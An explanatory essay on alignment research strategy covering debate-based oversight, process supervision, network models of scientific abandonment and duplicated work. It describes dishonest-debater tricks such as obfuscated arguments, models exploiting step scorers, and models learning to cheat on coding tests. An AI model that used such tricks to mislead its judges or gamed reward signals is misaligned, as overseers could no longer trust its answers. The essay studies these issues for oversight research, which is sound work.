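In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described early tests of debate that used people in place of AI systems, mostly on physics questions with surprising answers. They found several tricks that dishonest debaters could use and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which did not know how the debate had continued.

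The researchers found no remedy for a trick they called the obfuscated argument, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and neither side knows where. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, about five of ten such claims will be false, which is enough to support almost any conclusion. The honest debater can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument, and the judge cannot easily tell the two cases apart. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

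This failure came with the kind of explanation Steinhardt asks for. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might work only for small arguments, or for arguments that remain correct unless they contain many mistakes. They expected to learn more from theory and machine-learning experiments than from further debates between people.

Other researchers continued with human debates but used a different kind of question. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, April 2022) used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Fourteen paid writers argued for right and wrong answers and supported their arguments with quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with a story to choose between two answers. The workers did better when they saw the quotations, but adding the arguments did not help further.

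In October 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges chose the right answer 75% of the time with quotations alone and 72% of the time with quotations, arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

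The April trial had little chance of showing that debate works, because the writers never answered each other and rebuttal is the main reason to expect debate to help. Parrish and colleagues pointed this out and wrote that the result was not strong evidence against debate in general. In October, they concluded more firmly that debate did not help with reading comprehension, though they thought it might still help with highly technical questions.

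### What changed in 2023 and 2024

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection but changed almost everything else. The judges could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they liked, though this slightly lowered their score. Twelve of the 19 participants came from a university debating team. The baseline was also different. It was consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

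Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the result with AI debaters that Michael and colleagues had not found. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the version that a model rated most persuasive. In their tests, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

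| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | People | People who could read the story briefly | 75% | – | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People who could not read it | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People who could not read it | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People who could not read it | 60% | 78% | 88% |
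| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models that could not read it | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The later results are compatible with those of 2022 because they answer a different question. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who can skim the text. Michael and colleagues tested whether a second expert helps someone who has to rely on experts, a position closer to that of a person supervising a far more capable AI system. The debaters' skill also mattered, since GPT-4 debaters gave no advantage over consultancy but the optimised GPT-4 Turbo debaters did.

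The change also took persistence. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and later also at Anthropic, worked on all four of these reading-comprehension studies. Michael and colleagues began their pilots in autumn 2022, around when the second negative result appeared, and needed almost a year to finish. A team with a strict two-week limit would probably have stopped well before then.

Hiding a story from the judge creates only one kind of gap between judge and debater. A future AI system might also reason better than its supervisor, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They used AI models of varying strength as judges and 128 questions per task. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. They also did better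 with debate than unaided when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see, but on the other tasks debate helped little or not at all.

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They remained optimistic about debate, partly because models get much more training in answering questions than in judging debates. They also tried letting the AI system choose which answer to defend, and when it chose the wrong one, judges were much better at noticing in a debate than in a consultancy. Even so, the clearest gains up to 2024 came from giving judges access to information they lacked, and there was much less evidence that debate makes up for a judge's weaker reasoning.

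### Debate in 2025 and 2026

Theorists have meanwhile returned to the problem of obfuscated arguments. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as one where a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation to force an honest opponent to do an impractical amount. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed new rules, called prover-estimator debate, in which one AI system breaks the problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They proved that an honest strategy can win under these rules if the problem is stable enough, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates do not change the answer.

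*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives simpler rules and a stronger guarantee for the same class of stable problems. Neither proof covers unstable problems, and a proof about ideal debaters does not show how real models will behave. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of this kind should pay more attention to how AI systems learn. The obstacle from 2020 has therefore been reduced but not removed.

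Experiments have continued too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weak judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines judges who already have an opinion, a case Michael and colleagues had left open. In five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, people corrected their judgments and weaker AI models did not. The two papers may be compatible, since rewarding the better answer and giving up a mistaken belief are different tasks. But many debate experiments use AI judges as a cheap substitute for people, and the second paper suggests a failure with AI judges may not predict a failure with human ones.

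Six years after Barnes and Christiano's tests, the later successes have not shown that debate can supervise systems more capable than people, though the early failures don't show that it is useless. Researchers never completely abandoned debate, so it isn't an example of a revived method, but it does show what they would have missed by stopping in 2022.

### Process supervision

The second method concerns how to reward a model that solves problems in several steps. Under outcome supervision, the model earns a reward only for a correct final answer. Under process supervision, it earns a reward for each sound step. If a solution has five steps and errors in two of them cancel out, the model gets full marks under outcome supervision but three out of five under process supervision. Alignment researchers took an interest in process supervision because it rewards reasoning that people approve of,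 not just any route to the right answer.

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process supervision with outcome supervision on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The two methods produced about equally accurate final answers, and outcome supervision needed less human labelling. Someone who cared only about the answers could reasonably have dropped process supervision at that point. But the team also examined the reasoning and found that feedback on individual steps, or a learned imitation of that feedback, helped reduce errors in it.

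Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear difference in final answers as well. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained one model to score solutions step by step and another to score them by their final answers. Each model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The step-by-step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome scorer for 72.4%. Choosing the most common answer was correct for 69.6%.

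Lightman and colleagues noted that they used a more capable model, much more human feedback and harder problems than the earlier study. Because all three changed together, comparing the two studies cannot show which mattered most. The harder problems alone might explain the different results, because a long solution has more places to go wrong and grading only the final answer does little to locate the mistake.

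The method had another setback in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek listed step-scoring models among the unsuccessful attempts in its report on R1, a widely used reasoning model. DeepSeek said that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and that a model in training learns to exploit the scorer. It added that such scorers are good at ranking finished answers, but decided that in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computation.

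DeepSeek's verdict and the OpenAI result are compatible because Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to choose among existing solutions, whereas DeepSeek wanted to train a model with one. Long training against a scorer gives a model many more chances to learn whatever the scorer wrongly rewards. DeepSeek's short list of reasons was more informative than a bare report of failure because the reasons applied to more than one implementation. However, the list still covered only the versions that one company had tried.

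By 2026 many researchers were combining the two kinds of reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, cites Lightman and colleagues as evidence that feedback on steps can improve reasoning. It adds that rewards for steps are harder to collect, and easier to exploit if badly specified. *VeriGate* (2026) says the central challenge is now how to add process supervision to training without losing the reliability of checking the final answer, and no longer whether process supervision is useful.

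One solution is to use step scores only to compare answers with each other. A scorer may reward wrong solutions that read well, so *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the scores of wrong solutions as a group. If three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, subtracting their average leaves 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The model can still learn which of the three reasoned best, but wrong solutions get no reward on average. This brought consistent gains on several mathematics benchmarks. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a scorer that tracks where a chain of reasoning breaks and where a later step repairs it. The scorer learns from a few labelled steps and many final answers, and it consistently outperformed earlier step scorers.

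These newer designs address one of DeepSeek's complaints, that models exploit the scorer. But each paper tests its authors' own method, and teams that tried something similar without success had less reason to publish. The gains also come mostly from problems whose answers a computer can check. Alignment researchers most need process supervision for problems without such a check, where it remains largely unproven.

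### How often do researchers give up too early?

Debate and process supervision are poor guides to how often early failures mislead, because people tell the story of a method only if it comes back. In medicine, people tell the story of the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, but nobody writes the history of a treatment that failed once and would have failed again. Suppose researchers drop 100 methods, ten of which would have worked, and later revive four of those ten. Every well-known story will then be about a method dropped by mistake, even though researchers were right to drop 90 of the 100.

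A better estimate needs records of failed projects as well as successful ones. In *Learning When to Quit*, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018) used such records from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet and keeps every version of every proposal. They studied 16,091 proposals, of which 24% ended in publication. A proposal needs rough consensus among participants to succeed, and its authors can revise it as often as they like or give up.

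They fitted a statistical model to this record and estimated that about 60% of proposals could have reached a consensus, but that only about a third of those did. On these figures, around 40% of all proposals were good ones that their authors abandoned. Each revision of a good proposal had about a 17% chance of producing a consensus, and the abandoned proposals had gone through about two versions on average. A good proposal would reach a consensus within two versions only 31% of the time, so by the formula for a failed trial, two failures lower the probability that a proposal is good only from 60% to 51%. Many authors therefore gave up when their proposal still had about an even chance of being good.

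Some of those decisions may still have been right, since another revision takes time that the authors could spend on something else. The 60% is also a model's estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened to an abandoned proposal, and winning over a committee is different from making an AI method work. Ganglmair and colleagues also simulated researchers who start with the wrong expectations. Overconfidence did more harm than pessimism, so persisting with bad ideas could be the worse mistake even where giving up early was common.

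## Do research communities that share results fast settle on wrong answers more often?

When one researcher gives up on a good proposal too early, someone else may still take it up. The damage is greater if a whole field gives up at once because everyone has seen the same discouraging result. Philosophers of science have studied this danger with computer simulations. In some simulations, a group of scientists does better when its members know less about each other's results.

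### Two options, one slightly better

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published one of the earliest of these simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), adapting a model by two economists. His scientists choose between option A and option B, which could be an old drug and a new one. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Every round then has three steps:

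1. Each scientist picks the option she thinks is better and tries it a fixed number of times.
2. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network.
3. She updates her belief about B by Bayes' rule.

If she sees s successes and f failures with B, the rule gives

new odds = old odds × [(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)]^(s − f)

where the odds are the probability that B is better divided by the probability that it is worse. Results from A teach her nothing, because she already knows how often A works. So once every scientist prefers A, no more evidence about B arrives and the group stays wrong for good. Unlike the solver in Nicholas Wu's model, these scientists never have a reason to go back.

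### How one unlucky round misleads everyone

Suppose B works 60% of the time and the scientists think its rate is either 60% or 40%. Four of them are each 70% confident that B is better, and each tries it ten times. One gets three successes, and the others get five each. Five successes and five failures leave a belief unchanged, but three successes and seven failures multiply the odds that B is better by 1.5⁻⁴, or about 0.2.

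If all four share everything, they all drop to 32% and stop testing B. If they are arranged in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, the scientist opposite the unlucky one never sees the bad result and keeps testing B. The table shows what happens if every later set of ten tests gives the typical six successes.

| Confidence that B is better | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
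| Full sharing: all four scientists | 70% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Ring: the unlucky scientist | 70% | 32% | 32% | 70% |
| Ring: her two neighbours | 70% | 32% | 51% | 84% |
| Ring: the scientist opposite | 70% | 70% | 84% | 98% |

Sharing does not make misleading results more common. Forty pooled tests are misleading enough to make these scientists give up on B about 4% of the time, compared with about 5% for one scientist's ten tests. But when that happens with pooled results, all four scientists give up on B together, and none of them goes on to find the mistake.

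### Accuracy against speed

Zollman compared rings with complete networks, in which everyone sees everyone's results, and with wheels, in which one central scientist shares results with all the others. He used groups of three to ten scientists, and also tried every possible network of six. Groups with more connections reached agreement faster but were less often right. In his standard case, B works 50.1% of the time and each scientist runs 1,000 tests per round. Ten scientists settled on B in about 89% of simulations when connected in a complete network, and in about 97% when connected in a ring. The same trade-off appeared in a version he published in 2010, in which the scientists are uncertain about both options.

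But a difference between 50% and 50.1% is extremely hard to detect. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of a wide range of settings. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%, because misleading results become rarer as B improves. When B works 50.1% of the time, about 46% of batches of 1,000 tests give fewer than 500 successes. That share falls to about 25% when B works 51% of the time, and to about 5% when it works 52.5% of the time.

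Smaller batches increased the ring's advantage. Larger groups reduced it, because they collect so much evidence that bad luck rarely misleads them. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original 50.1%, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the complete network needed 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. If a round took a month, the complete network would take less than two years and the ring about 165 years, and the extra time would prevent an error that the complete network makes about once in 114 attempts.

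The result also depends on how scientists choose what to test. Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld later simulated groups of eight whose members sometimes try the option they consider worse. The ring performed better when members rarely did this, and the complete network performed better when they did it often. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both advantages shrank as the difference between the options became clearer.

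Zollman's view has become more qualified. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), he writes that there is no clear-cut answer to whether more connections are good or bad. He still thinks that hard problems require a group to keep several options open, but he notes that this slows agreement and that whether the delay is worth it depends on the problem.

### Sharing data and sharing opinions

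Other simulations give the opposite result, partly because they model communication differently. Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, compared three kinds of communication under identical conditions. In each of 100 rounds, every member of a ten-person group gathered one piece of evidence and then, depending on the kind being tested, shared the raw result with their neighbours, averaged beliefs with them, or told them only whether they believed the hypothesis. Sharing raw results worked best when everyone interpreted the evidence correctly. Groups that shared only yes-or-no statements were generally less accurate than groups that didn't communicate at all, and often nearly all their members became certain of the same answer, whether right or wrong.

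Sharing raw results did no harm in Assaad's simulation because the simulated scientists keep gathering evidence whatever they believe. In Zollman's simulation, they stop testing an option they no longer favour, and the danger comes from combining this with sharing. A field that continues to test unpopular methods can therefore share its results freely.

Opinions are riskier to share because listeners can't tell how much evidence is behind them. Zollman illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing a few marbles in private, then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your evidence. The second and third may have been following the first, but their answers still make red slightly more likely. You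 therefore say "red" too, and so does everyone after you, even if most of the marbles drawn after the first turn are blue. Laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way.

Experiments on searching for better solutions are less consistent. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) describes one by Derex and Boyd, in which teams of six developed technologies by building on earlier discoveries. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Less connected teams were much more likely to reach them, because small groups explored different paths and then combined what they had found. An experiment by Mason and Watts found that poorly connected groups generally did worse, although Zollman lists it among those that support limiting information. These experiments used short tasks and small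 groups, so they provide little evidence about how a research field behaves over several years.

### The ulcer story

Zollman's main historical example is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but he had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. In the usual account, his study led the whole field to drop the bacterial theory for almost 30 years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*, for which they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman argued that if fewer people had read or believed Palmer's study, some might have kept looking for bacteria and found the answer sooner.

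*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examines how many researchers were still studying bacteria as a cause of ulcers when Palmer published. Of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other causes. The string "acid" appeared in 145. The field had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published, so he cannot have persuaded it to do so.

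Radomski and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers could not reproduce their results. From 1943 surgeons treated ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid production, which seemed to work. During the Second World War ulcers became common among soldiers, and many doctors attributed them to stress. The first reason resembles a shallow trial more than a misleading result that spreads too fast, because researchers had tested a few versions of the bacterial idea but not the correct one.

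The search left out papers in other languages. It may also have missed some papers on bacteria, because software indexed many of the older papers without human checking. Citation records from the period are too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. Even with these gaps, the search provides more evidence than the usual account had.

Radomski and colleagues also argue more generally that a widely read study reaches more people who might notice its flaws, as well as more people it might mislead. A 1940 paper, which Palmer cited, had already warned that the type of stain mattered. The scientists in Zollman's model can only count successes and failures, so none of them could have pointed this out. Good replacements for the ulcer example are hard to find, because researchers usually split into camps over a surprising result instead of all changing their minds. Zollman's model still shows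 how fast sharing could mislead a field, but the ulcer case, which was the best evidence that this has ever happened, no longer supports it.

### Remedies other than silence

Even if the danger is real, sharing less is an odd remedy. The ring's advantage is greatest when good data are scarce, which is also when scientists have most to gain from seeing each other's data. Rosenstock and colleagues would instead let everyone see all the results and change how scientists respond to them. Some scientists could keep testing an option that looks worse, or the field could agree on how much evidence it needs before dropping one. In the example with four scientists, everyone drops B after pooling the first 40 test results about 4% of the time. If they agreed to wait for 100 results before deciding, that would fall to about 1%.

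Wu and O'Connor ask which remedies would be practical and ethical in real science. They reject permanent limits on communication because such limits would be hard to impose, would slow work on easy problems for little benefit, and could leave a field permanently divided. They see more value in temporary isolation. When astronomers produced an image of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope, four teams worked separately and compared their images only at the end, so that no team could copy another's mistakes.

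Wu and O'Connor mainly propose that funders give most of their money to the approaches that look best and reserve smaller amounts for the others. Where experts disagree about which look best, funders could choose among the applications by weighted lottery. Wu and O'Connor also suggest compensating people for the risk of working on unpromising ideas, since they are less likely to make a discovery. Stubbornness also helps groups in some simulations, but people who never change their minds can prevent a group from ever agreeing.

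### How well does the model fit alignment research?

Applying Zollman's model to alignment is an argument by analogy. Testing whether the model describes alignment research would require data on who reads whose results, how much the methods differ, and how often the whole field stops testing a method. None of the studies discussed here collected such data for alignment.

Parts of the field resemble the conditions in which fast sharing makes a community more likely to settle on a wrong answer. Researchers post their results online as soon as they are ready, so nearly all of them can see each other's work. There can also be few independent tests. For example, the main critical tests of sparse autoencoders came from five teams that shared some researchers and largely used the same models.

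Some tests are also noisy. Michael and colleagues, for example, found that debate had a ten-point lead over consultancy, based on 250 judgments. If debate's true advantage were only three percentage points and the judgments were independent, a study of that size would show consultancy ahead about 29% of the time, so a field that dropped debate after one such result would often be wrong.

Other alignment questions are easy by the model's standards. When researchers tried to steer a language model's output towards a concept, prompting scored more than five times as high as sparse autoencoders. Bad luck is very unlikely to reverse a gap that wide, so sharing the result quickly saves time. The risk in the model applies more to choices between research directions, where a single test may be a year-long project and the whole field may complete only a dozen.

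Alignment researchers also rarely all abandon a method at once. Many kept working on sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved on, and a few people kept testing debate after two negative results. In the ring of four, one scientist who continues is enough to bring the others back. The same can happen in a field that shares everything, if someone persists and the others still read the results. A promising alignment method is therefore more likely to have too few people working on it for a long time than to disappear for good.

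AI companies read public research but keep some of their own results private. In simulations by Jingyi Wu, which Wu and O'Connor describe, this one-way sharing mostly benefits the group that withholds its results, unlike the isolation that the model favours. Outsiders have less evidence, so they spend longer on options that look poor, and the secretive group learns from their work as well as its own. The outsiders can end up preferring the worse option. In alignment, a company might learn privately that a safety method fails while academics spend another year on it, or that a method works after academics have dropped it. Wu and O'Connor support requiring companies to share research, which would reduce both risks.

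Zollman's model also assumes that each option's success rate never changes, whereas new AI models can make an old method work better or worse. Process supervision, for example, did better in its second large test, which used a stronger model but also differed in other ways. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil argue in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* that if everyone takes the best current action, they will be slower to learn that conditions have changed, and that fast communication makes variety harder to maintain. Researchers could catch such changes by rerunning a few dropped methods on each new generation of models, which is becoming easier as AI agents take over more of the work.

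## How much alignment work is done twice, and is it wasted?

Researchers who rerun a dropped method on a newer model repeat old work on purpose. During a wave, two or more teams may also accidentally do substantially the same work at the same time, without building on each other (concurrent duplication). The extra work can be wasted, but it can also serve as a replication that tests whether the first result holds. Its value depends mostly on what the second team did differently.

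### What a second attempt is worth

Take again a method with a 30% chance of working, and a shallow trial that would recognise a working method 20% of the time. One failure lowers the chance that the method works to 26%. If five teams run such trials independently and all fail, it falls to

(0.3 × 0.8⁵) / (0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7) = 12%.

But if the five teams used the same model, data and tools, they may all have failed for the same reason. In the extreme case, the first failure guarantees the other four, and the chance stays at 26% after five times the work.

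Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the teams share a setup that has only a 40% chance of being able to detect a working method. If it can, each trial of a working method succeeds half the time. A single trial still detects a working method 20% of the time, but five failures lower the chance that the method works only to about 21%. A thousand more failures with that setup would leave it above 20%, because the setup may be at fault. One more failure with an unrelated setup would lower it to 17%.

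The same reasoning applies to successes. If a trial passes 80% of working methods and 10% of useless ones, one success raises the chance that a method works from 30% to 77%, and a second, independent success raises it to 96%. If the second team repeats a flaw that could have produced a false success in the first trial, its success may add no evidence.

*MACC* (2026) argues that researchers already test the same hypotheses repeatedly because competition for credit makes them withhold results, and that large numbers of uncoordinated AI agents could make this worse. The paper offers no measurements to support this. But agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistakes, in which case a hundred failed attempts could provide little more evidence than one.

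### Overlaps in alignment research

The wave of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) included several overlapping projects. In autumn 2023, a team at Anthropic and a group including Cunningham and Ewart published their first results within weeks of each other, too close together for either to be a follow-up. The overlap showed early on that more than one group could find readable latents.

The six SAE designs of spring and summer 2024 were more alike in aim than in content. The newer ones helped little with probing, but the variety was still useful. Korznikov and colleagues needed several designs to compare when they later showed how much the choice of design matters.

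The critical tests published between October 2024 and March 2025 overlapped more usefully. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind considered their own probing result alongside separate studies of probing, unlearning and steering. They thought no single negative result should change anyone's mind much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. More tests on harmful prompts alone would not have supported that inference, because it depends on results from a range of tasks.

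The overlap also weakened DeepMind's one positive result, that SAEs helped find quirks in its training data. In light of Kantamneni and colleagues' success with simpler methods, Smith and colleagues conceded that they could plausibly have found the quirks without SAEs, given more time. Farrell and colleagues' unlearning test became part of SAEBench, a collection of tests for new SAEs. The papers mostly tested the same models and SAEs, so by the arithmetic above, Kantamneni and colleagues' repeat on a Llama model was probably worth more than another set of experiments on Gemma.

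A closer case of concurrent duplication came in October 2025, when two groups released work on inoculation prompting. The technique is meant for training data that teaches a model something unwanted along with something useful, such as cheating on tests while it learns to write code. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model, which misbehaves less than it would after ordinary training. Wichers and colleagues write in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that they discovered they were testing the same idea as Daniel Tan's group, and that Tan suggested the name. According to a post announcing the work, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups found out too late for a merger to make sense, so they agreed on a common name and coordinated the release.

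The two papers tested the method on different problems. Wichers and colleagues reduced cheating, flattery, toxic language and reliance on misleading patterns in the data. According to Anthropic's summary, Tan's group prevented a model from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training, and stopped traits from passing from one model to another. Meanwhile, a third group, Azarbal and colleagues, was applying the idea during reinforcement learning.

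But the two papers could also share a mistake. A model trained with any unusual instruction might learn to misbehave only when it sees that instruction, and so behave better without it, even if the instruction had nothing to do with the behaviour. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* later deliberately repeated seven experiments from the two papers, with irrelevant instructions as a control, and exposed this problem, which the agreement between the two teams had not. The confound probably doesn't explain all of the two papers' results. Wichers and colleagues had found that instructions tend to work better if they produce more of the unwanted behaviour before training. We wouldn't expect this if any instruction could produce the effect, though Anthropic describes the relationship as noisy.

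### How to measure duplication

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much alignment work is duplicated. One way to estimate it would be to search for similar text in papers posted within, say, three months of each other, and then have people read the closest pairs.

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) made a similar comparison of papers published up to five years apart. For each of eight fields, including machine learning, they took 300 papers a year and looked for passages that closely resembled passages in 3,000 papers from the previous five years. In 2025, 25.2% of papers contained at least one match, and the average share of matching text was about three times its level in 2015–2020. They also had AI models reduce each passage to its main idea and compare those ideas. This produced 139 pairs with essentially the same idea in 2025, more than five times the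 earlier yearly average.

These figures show that repetition is growing, but they do not measure how often researchers do the same work at the same time. The earlier papers came from previous years, so the later researchers could often have read them. Two papers can also share a passage, or even an idea, and still make different contributions.

Deciding whether two projects are the same takes human judgement. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) includes a procedure that researchers could adapt. Annotators read a research idea and the abstracts of the 20 most similar earlier papers, then say whether any paper shares both the idea's core problem and its core approach. A shared topic is not enough for a match, but a paper can still match if a minor detail is missing. When two annotators disagree, a third judges the case without seeing their answers, and the majority decides.

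Researchers also use citations to find duplicates. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) treats two papers as twins if different teams published them in the same year and other researchers repeatedly cite them side by side. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), searched for papers with very similar patterns of later citations. They checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand and confirmed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 came from independent teams; in the other 30, the same researchers had spread their findings over several papers.

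The nearest estimate for machine learning comes from Huang (2026), who applied this method in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* to 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Filtering left 162 candidate pairs of simultaneous discoveries, four of which were on the same topic. Even if all 162 were real, they would involve at most 324 papers, or 0.9% of the total. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, perhaps because AI researchers post their work so quickly that a parallel discovery becomes a follow-up.

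That conclusion may be too reassuring. The search could only find pairs in which both papers were submitted to ICLR, and it required citations from other ICLR papers, so it would have missed a duplicate that came second and was never cited. Such duplicates may be among the 71% of rejected submissions that, according to Huang, never reappeared elsewhere.

Surveys can include work that was never published. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a 1974 survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists said they had been "scooped" at least once, meaning someone else published their result first. But surveys depend on memory, and people who dropped a project may never learn that another team was working on it. Surveys are better at showing how competition affects people. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one mathematician describes losing a result to a group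 that used AI, and another is now afraid to share ongoing work. If that fear spreads, researchers will discover overlaps later and have fewer chances to collaborate.

A register of projects in progress would be the most direct way to measure duplicated work. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, once had an informal version. As Hill and Stein describe, a team would announce that it had grown crystals of a protein, and others usually left that protein alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. An alignment register would miss projects at companies that keep their plans private, and a two-week exploration might end before anyone registered it.

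All the methods based on papers miss unpublished work, and this is their largest gap. Suppose that five teams try the same idea, all fail, and each has a 20% chance of publishing. There is a 74% chance that only one of them publishes or none do, in which case anyone counting papers would miss the duplication.

### Races in structural biology

Economists have measured simultaneous duplication most carefully in structural biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used records from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit a structure before they publish it. The bank keeps the structure hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later, so two teams that deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public must have solved it independently.

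Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. If one project in each race was necessary, the other 1,668 were duplicates, which is 2.5% of all projects. This count covers only teams that had nearly finished, so it leaves out any team that gave up earlier after seeing a rival's paper.

The losing teams' work was not all wasted. They still published 85% of their projects, though their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners'. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that were scooped after their first experiments but before depositing anything. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams scooped later, but they tended to add further structures and more analysis of what the protein does, so some potential duplicates became follow-up studies.

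Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen, and compared the answers with the records:

| | Scientists' estimate | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations after being scooped | 59% | 21% |

A survey of alignment researchers' fears could therefore overstate duplication badly.

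The 5% figure may not apply to alignment. In the survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never share findings before journal publication, while alignment researchers often post theirs right away, which should shorten overlaps. But waves tend to increase overlap, because they draw many people to the same method at the same time. Duplication is also harder to identify in alignment, because two teams can test the same method on different models and both learn something, whereas a protein has one correct structure.

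### Rushed work that others redo

Competition can also cause repeated work later, if the first team rushes and others have to redo its work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used facts available before anyone started on a protein structure, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how important the structure would be. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were four percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures' measured quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

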